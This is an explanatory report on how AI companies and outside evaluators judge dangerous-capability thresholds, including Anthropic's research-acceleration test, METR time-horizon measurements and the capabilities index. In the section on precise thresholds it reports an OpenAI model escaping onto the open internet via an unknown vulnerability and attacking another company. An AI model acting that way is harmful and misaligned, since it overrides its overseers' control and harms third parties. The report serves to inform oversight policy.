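# How AI progress data and expert judgment are combined into judgments about dangerous capabilities

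## What a capability-threshold judgment is and who makes it

A capability-threshold judgment is a decision about whether an AI system has reached, or will soon reach, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The abilities at issue could contribute to a catastrophe: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out large-scale cyberattacks, and automating AI research. AI companies make most of these judgments under safety policies they write themselves, while outside evaluators, governments and forecasters supply evidence or check the reasoning. The judgments should come before any disaster, so they are based on indirect evidence such as test scores, short trends and specialists' opinions.

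In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's own progress. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties new safeguards to such a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the test in two parts. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the speed-up, rather than, say, a faster supply of computing power. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. But it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), because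 its best internal benchmarks could barely keep up with its models.

### From test data to action

Reaching an answer like that one takes a chain of inferences, starting from test data. Anthropic runs its models on many benchmarks, including CoBench, an internal test of how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8%, while Mythos 5, previously its top model, scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could stand in for its whole research staff would score about 85%.

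Anthropic derives a capability estimate from the data. It measures the pace of progress as the slope over time of a capabilities index, which gives each model one score computed statistically from many benchmarks. Anthropic then compares the estimate with the threshold by asking whether the slope has doubled and whether AI is the reason.

The end of the chain is action. Anthropic plans to have four safeguards in place by the time its models reach the doubling:

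- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- logs of all critical AI development activity, which AI searches for signs of trouble;
- systematic assessments of how its models tend to behave, including a look at their internal workings;
- internal attack-testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do.

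The planned safeguards become due only if the judgment is that a model has crossed the threshold. Errors in the earlier steps carry through to that judgment. If the benchmarks stop registering real gains, the index can rise too slowly, which makes progress look slower than it is and delays the safeguards.

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, set in advance by a safety policy or law, at which stronger safeguards or other action are due. A *determination* is an organisation's formal finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. A *warning line* is a level of ability set below the threshold to give time to prepare. For instance, a company whose threshold is AI progress at twice the old pace might start building its safeguards once it measures progress at one and a half times the old pace.

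Anthropic's doubling is a threshold because reaching it triggers a requirement for safeguards. Anthropic also called it a "potential early warning" of the outcome it fears, a runaway in which automated research yields the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. An outsider could therefore agree with the company about the danger and still doubt its judgment about whether the threshold has been crossed. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, did so in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

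### Why it gets harder to rule a capability out

Anthropic's August finding was a *rule-out*, an argument that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators usually make this argument by picking a task that any model with the dangerous capability could do. They then try to get the model's best performance by giving it good tools, good prompts and enough computing power, a process called *capability elicitation*. If the model still fails, they conclude that it lacks the capability.

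If a model fails the easy task, evaluators can infer that it lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. As models improve, they pass more of these tasks until the test reaches *saturation*, meaning that scores are too high to show differences or growth. The developer can then no longer use the test to argue that its model is safe, though the high scores don't show that the model is dangerous either. Evaluators can write harder tests, but these take longer to build and measure something closer to the dangerous ability, so a model's failure on them leaves a smaller margin of safety.

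By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated. As a result, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it hoped to develop new methods for assessing automated research, "especially as current methods saturate".

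METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. That last argument is also a rule-out, but it can be made only after the model has been in use for a while. The difficulty of testing extends beyond one company. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research-related abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

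### Who produces what

AI companies judge whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. All the frontier developers have adopted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call on them to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require safety frameworks of this kind. It cites a METR survey of twelve published safety policies that found capability thresholds in nine. Companies often check those thresholds with internal tests that outsiders cannot inspect, so the same company may set the threshold, run the test and announce the result.

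Outside evaluators write reviews, in which they check the company's written argument, and assessments, in which they draw their own conclusions from the underlying data. How far a reader should trust either depends a good deal on what the evaluators saw and who could cut their text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

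METR had far more evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes eleven weeks of access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff interviews, although METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models themselves. The unreleased scores were valuable because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, the results from public models alone could still be explained as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The public saw little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

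An assessment can also cover several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of these documents is a determination, and a company can keep its own finding after reading one.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models and publish the results. A typical result is how far a model gets through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Someone still has to judge whether that result means the model has reached a threshold defined by attacks on real, defended targets.

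International panels mostly review other people's studies and publish a synthesis rather than doing their own testing. This is slower, and the synthesis tends to be cautious where there are few studies. According to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), the panel behind this year's international AI safety report noted that some studies suggest AI helps substantially more with bioweapons development than browsing the internet does, but that more work is needed to confirm this.

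Forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, publish probabilities that AI will have a capability by a given date, such as "a 40% chance that AI can do this by the end of 2027". Companies can use these forecasts to estimate how long they have left to get their safeguards ready, which a determination about today's models does not cover.

### What each kind of evidence can show

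All of these bodies draw on much the same stock of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | How well a model does clearly specified tasks with gradable answers | How well it does open-ended work, or anything beyond the hardest question |
| Trends | How fast scores are rising, and whether the rate has changed | Why the rate changed, or whether it will last |
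| Controlled trials | Whether people do a task better with AI than without it | What newer models would do for them, or for people unlike the participants |
| Surveys | Where staff think AI helps them, and roughly how much | How much faster the organisation as a whole gets results |
| Usage records | How much work passes through AI, and of what sort | Whether the extra output is worth having |
| Expert opinion | A considered answer where no test exists | How accurate that answer is, until events settle it |

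The limits are easier to see when one compares several kinds of evidence about the same company. Usage records show that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team, looking at trends and much else, concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

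These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. An engineer can write an experiment in an afternoon and then wait for the computing time to run it. In Cotra's rough model, researchers' labour is only one input to progress, so doubling the overall pace might take something like a tenfold speed-up of the researchers. Cotra grants that this figure is very uncertain, but it shows that a reader who took the poll as an estimate of the overall pace could be badly wrong.

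Benchmarks can also give different results. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's capabilities index. Mowshowitz equates the index gain to about a month of progress and guesses that the index understates the capabilities of a model built for internal work. Expert judgments sometimes draw on very few people. When Anthropic looked at whether AI was accelerating other technologies, its estimate of a 10% speed-up in robotics research came from one interviewee.

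Better records would help with some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee the agents that do it.

### The two errors

A determination can wrongly place a model below the threshold (a *missed crossing*) or wrongly place it above (a *false alarm*).

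If a company misses a threshold crossing, it continues to use the model, and perhaps sell it, without the safeguards that the model's abilities call for. Most of the harm falls on people who had no say. The harms that Anthropic lists for automated research range from a sudden shift of power between nations to humanity losing control of civilisation. When the threshold also serves as an early warning, the first loss is time. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR published its doubts on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. If progress was running at twice the old rate, those months brought as much progress as nearly eight months would have before.

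A false alarm hurts the company first, because it pays for safeguards it does not yet need and may delay a product, leaving customers waiting while competitors carry on. Anthropic argues that the public can also lose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes its reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations. This is a serious argument about pauses, but it is weaker for the doubling threshold, where the planned safeguards are security work, logging and testing, so a false alarm would mostly waste money and staff time.

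So much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the organisation that makes the determination, but only a small part of the harm from a missed crossing does. Competition adds to the incentive not to declare a crossing. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the line or find some way to ignore the event. But he also expects developers to act on a model that is plainly dangerous even if it is technically under the line. In that case, the wording of thresholds would matter less than the judgment of the people applying them.

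How sure one needs to be before acting depends on how harmful each error would be. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the harm from a missed crossing and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* if one acts, treating the model as over the line, and *p* × *M* if one treats it as under the line. Acting therefore does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This means *p* must exceed 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, but only 10% if a missed crossing is nine times as harmful. A company that counts only its own losses and a government that counts everyone's could therefore agree exactly on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. METR called Anthropic's crossing in July "plausible", which might not mean a probability above 50% but very likely means one above 10%.

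## Turning a threshold into a question that evidence can answer

An organisation can act at a chosen probability only if it knows what the probability refers to. Published thresholds often leave this open by using words such as "significantly" and "severe", which can lead two careful readers to opposite answers from the same evidence. So before collecting evidence, someone has to turn the wording into a question that a measurement or forecast could settle.

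### The current wording

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, the test Cotra paraphrased. The policy has two further thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at either of these, Anthropic commits to filters, access controls and security measures regardless of what its competitors do.

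OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. The Critical level for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

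Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It has separate levels for automating AI research and for accelerating it. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The table paraphrases the main thresholds. Its OpenAI and Google entries are based on the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce from the 2025 versions.

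| Threshold | What has to be true | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, pace of research | Capabilities improve at twice the old rate, or Anthropic expects them to, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without significant AI help, and the fastest sustained rate seen without it |
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not stated |
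| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model does for a well-funded team what only a few hundred specialists could otherwise do | A world with only the best AI of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High cyber | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | The model alone builds exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Not stated |
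| Google DeepMind, cyber | The model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Attackers without generative AI |

OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, while Google's cyber level describes harm. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold; it dropped the category in February 2026.

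In May, Anthropic changed its wording for novel weapons to set a lower bar for harm. Its February report described weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, whereas the current threshold covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the new wording counts only models that stand in for scarce experts, and Mowshowitz worries that a model could help with such weapons in other ways.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies choose their own thresholds but sets rules for the form those thresholds take. A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Requiring this estimate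 is useful because a company can't sensibly forecast when a model will cross a threshold until it has decided what would count as crossing it.

### From wording to question

The doubling test leaves a lot for the reader to fill in, starting with the quantity to be doubled. Anthropic specifies the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" and gives an example using the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. If each improves threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A reader who took "double" to mean 18-fold would set the bar at only about 1.3 times the old pace, since log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

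The comparison period matters just as much. Anthropic's February wording described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. The current baseline is the fastest progress over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions, so someone has to judge when AI's contributions became significant. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI's contributions. If so, those faster months could belong in the baseline, which would raise the threshold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a tripled pace more concretely, as every year bringing as much improvement as the three years from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

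The counterfactual, the pace of progress without AI's help, also matters. Suppose the fastest past pace on a capabilities index was 10 points a year. If progress is now 12 points a year but would have slowed to 6 without AI, then AI has doubled the pace relative to the counterfactual, yet progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic decided in July not to count such a case, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel the gains from AI. Suppose instead that progress is 20 points a year but would have been 15 without AI, thanks to extra computing power. This case would not count either, because progress is double the old pace but only a third faster than the counterfactual.

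Nobody can observe the pace of progress without AI, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The evaluator should state the assumed conditions, such as the same staff and computing power but only the AI tools of 2023.

Evaluators also need to elicit capabilities consistently across tests, or better prompts and bigger budgets in later tests will look like faster progress. In a 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step. Its policy then moved from a fixed elicitation budget to matching the effort expected of attackers. That standard suits tests for weapons capabilities, but for measuring the pace of research, a better standard is probably the effort of the company's own researchers.

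A question about Anthropic's threshold can easily omit a date, because the threshold covers what the company will "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November on the basis of future models, without naming the models or giving a date. The day before, it had assessed that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and METR's doubts concerned the models of mid-July. All three judgments could be right because they cover different models and dates, but Anthropic's forecast is very hard to score without a date.

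The remaining choice is how probable it must be that a threshold has been met before the developer has to act. Anthropic's text mixes several standards of proof. Anthropic must "determine" that the threshold is met, but AI need only be a "plausible" cause, and further acceleration must seem "likely". OpenAI's framework refers to models that "reach" a level, but in 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which could be true even if the probability of such capabilities were only 10%.

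With these choices made, one answerable question would be: what is the probability that Anthropic's best models, released or not, gained index points during 2026 at least twice as fast as each of two baseline rates? The first baseline is the rate during the fastest run of three model generations before 2025. The second is the rate the models would have reached in 2026 with the same staff and computing power but only 2023's AI tools. All three rates assume that testers put in the same effort throughout. Anthropic would start the safeguards if the probability exceeded, say, 20%. People could dispute every one of these choices, but each would be explicit.

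### Faster workers and faster progress

Much of the confusion about this threshold comes from using "speed-up" for four different quantities:

- one worker's speed, or how much faster a person works with AI;
- total research output, or how much useful research the organisation produces in a month;
- the pace of progress, or how fast the capabilities of its models improve;
- AI's part in that pace, or how much slower progress would be without AI.

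Even a figure for how much AI speeds up one worker is ambiguous. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in response to a reported fourfold gain among Anthropic's staff. The figure could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, though some were low-value tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

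On the most generous reading, everyone works four times as fast, but the computing power available for experiments has not grown. Redwood Research models research output as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times the output. Only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The new pace is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, a little over 1.75 times the old one. Doubling the pace would require 2.5 times the research output, and so about 5.3 times the labour.

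These figures depend heavily on the exponent, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, four times the labour slightly more than doubles the pace, and with 0.3 it raises the pace by only about a third. Doubling the pace takes about 3.7 times the labour with 0.7 and about 21 times with 0.3. Redwood Research puts the AI Futures Project's figure for a doubling at about 8 times, while Anthropic's statement about the survey implied something like 40. An evaluator who starts from a productivity figure should therefore publish the conversion as well as the result.

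The formula's input is also uncertain. Redwood Research guessed that the true gain in labour was closer to 1.55 times than 4 times. With a gain of 1.55, the same formula gives a pace only about 1.2 times the old one.

AI's contribution to the pace of progress needs separate evidence, because a company can automate a lot of work without progressing faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the extent of automation separately from its effects. Its measures include research headcount, the division of computing power and how researchers spend their time. Headcount and computing power are particularly useful because growth in either could explain a faster pace without any help from AI. The paper also points out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, so they provide little evidence of whether AI can choose which research ideas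 to pursue.

### How Anthropic's research threshold moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into a level for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. The entry-level threshold concerned what a single model could do, and evaluators could investigate it by giving the model a junior researcher's tasks.

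Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep a model under the lighter safeguards only if it could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

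Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and adopted the doubling test. In April it clarified that the pace of progress had to double, not the productivity of researchers. The July revision excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown.

The doubling test is easier to assess in some ways. Evaluators can compute the pace from a series of scores, and the test is closer to the runaway progress Anthropic fears than a junior researcher's task list is. It is also easier to rule out because it is probably further away. By Redwood Research's calculations, AI could replace many junior staff without producing a fivefold gain in labour. Outsiders have some reason for suspicion when a company finds a threshold hard to rule out and then adopts a more distant one. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5,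 whether or not they crossed the old threshold.

The test is harder in other ways. Evaluators can't run it on one model before release, because measuring a pace requires several models and some time. They also need a counterfactual and a lot of private data. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier, more measurable thresholds might be sensible. It seems a mistake not to have kept the entry-level test as a warning line.

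### Precise numbers or room for judgment

The loose wording of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold leaves room for dispute about whether a model has reached it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this was not Critical. Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. The threshold's phrase "all severity levels" allows either reading, and OpenAI decides which one applies.

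*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar criticism of the term "superhuman research-scientist", which OpenAI does not clearly distinguish from the narrow superhuman skills that models already have. The post calls for concrete lines fixed in advance and for outside bodies to judge whether they have been crossed. It notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed external evaluators for biology and cyber but none for self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks companies should honour a threshold even when a crossing seems not to count, because they will find rationalisations when they are in a hurry to release. Mowshowitz would still let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a model is about to cross the threshold.

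The best argument for loose rules is Anthropic's experience with precise ones. Its first policy required a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the danger level, but the company later found that its methods could not establish one. The same policy required testing every three months, which pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. Anthropic also argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. It now asks developers for a strong argument that risk is low, and admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

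A number can also give a false sense of certainty. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures for mid-July. Nobody can measure the pace of progress that finely, so with a strict cut-off at 2, the decision would have depended on measurement error.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for all companies and a shared way of measuring it, but would let each company be stricter. For cyberattacks, they convert thresholds into expected annual harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. The result depends on some very uncertain inputs. They use about $500 billion a year as the baseline harm from cybercrime, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, and they chose many of the other values for illustration. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too limited to support any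 number.

Their proposal is more convincing for automated research, where they measure AI progress, fit a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They argue that one minimum rate could cover all three companies' wording. The companies would still have to agree on an index and a baseline, and let outsiders see the scores of unreleased models.

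## Turning test scores into a measure of progress

The doubling test depends on a rate of progress, which raw test scores cannot provide. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The small gain after 2023 therefore doesn't show that progress had almost stopped. Evaluators need a scale that still measures progress after models reach the ceiling of any one test. They mostly use the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, and the capabilities index.

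### The time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The procedure has four steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
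2. A model attempts each task six times, with software around it that lets it use tools. A program marks each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in a form equivalent to this:

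ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by *β* every time the task length doubles.

For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the success rate is about 23%. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, at about 48 minutes.

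The 50% horizon says nothing about how quickly success falls away on either side of it. All three models in this table have a 4-hour horizon:

| Task length | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.4 | Exponential decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 83% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 69% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 31% | 6% |
| *80% horizon* | *48 minutes* | *22 minutes* | *77 minutes* |

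The model with the flatter slope does better on long tasks, yet its 80% horizon is less than half the other model's. This can be an artefact of the logistic curve, which has only two adjustable numbers per model. Extra successes on very long tasks flatten the whole curve and can lower a model's 80% horizon even if it is no worse on short tasks. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note by Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026), concedes this and describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought". Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

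The last column assumes that the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a task takes a person. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares this assumption with METR's logistic curve on mathematical programming problems. The two curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of the same order of magnitude, so the choice between them matters little for comparing models. It could matter a lot for ruling out a dangerous capability. For a dangerous task that takes a person 16 hours, it could mean the difference between a 23% and a 6% estimated chance of success.

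A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a model with a 4-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every 4-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

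### The capabilities index

The time horizon requires a human time for every task, which most benchmarks lack. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, does without human times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, computes the index using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from the pattern of scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as:

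score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)))

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*<sub>b</sub> is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The models need not have taken the same tests. If one model took MMLU and a harder exam, and another took that same exam and a third, even harder one, the exam they share links all three benchmarks.

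Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and one at 160 scores 73%. Models at 180 and 190 score 95% and 98%. A 10-point gain in capability adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top, so the index can keep rising steadily while scores on an old benchmark level off.

The points have no natural meaning. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, Epoch gives up an interpretable unit so that it can combine many benchmarks. The choice of unit doesn't affect the ratio used in the doubling test, because changing the unit multiplies the old and new slopes equally. But a ratio of two means "twice as fast" only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which benchmark scores alone can't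 establish.

Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls it an internal fork, meaning a copy the company maintains separately. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic revised the names in it to distinguish the fork from Epoch's public leaderboard. The main practical difference is that Anthropic can place unreleased models on the AECI, as it did with Model 2, whereas the public index depends on scores that outsiders can obtain. Scores on one index aren't comparable with scores on the other. According to Cotra, the AECI is also the measure METR reported in its assessment of Anthropic.

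### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure what models could do. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, which includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

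The update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Going from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later, would instead imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The gap is modest, but it shows that the figure depends on which models, tasks and dates go into the fit.

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them. They did much worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks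 that are hard to score, so these results reflect weak current performance rather than a lack of progress.

The gap may come from how models are trained and tested. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Such tasks are also easy to put in a benchmark, so both the time horizon and the capabilities index are biased towards the work that models learn fastest. For Anthropic's threshold on replacing its whole research staff, the failure to design a useful evaluation is probably better evidence than the 27-hour figure. The bias in these measures matters less for the doubling test, because AI that was excellent at coding but poor at choosing research directions might still double the pace of progress.

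### Errors in the scores

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch under a ceiling. The ceiling can also distort an index. Suppose faulty questions limit even a perfect model to 93% on the benchmark in the example above. The formula would then place that model 26 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Harder benchmarks correct this, as long as enough models take both the old and new tests.

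When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its ability ends, so the top of the confidence interval for its time horizon rises sharply. In April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, which Becker remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

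Saturation also makes the choice of statistical method more important. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changing those for older models less. Alexander Barry's note *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives this as an example of how the estimates are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. The correction may explain why Becker remembered a higher figure for Opus 4.6.

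Measuring recent models more precisely requires more long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models narrowed considerably, but by May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Each extension costs more than the last. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

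Six runs of a model on one task provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share is 83%. Many tasks also resemble each other, since the 228 tasks belong to just 79 families. An evaluator who treats every run as independent evidence will report an uncertainty interval that is too narrow.

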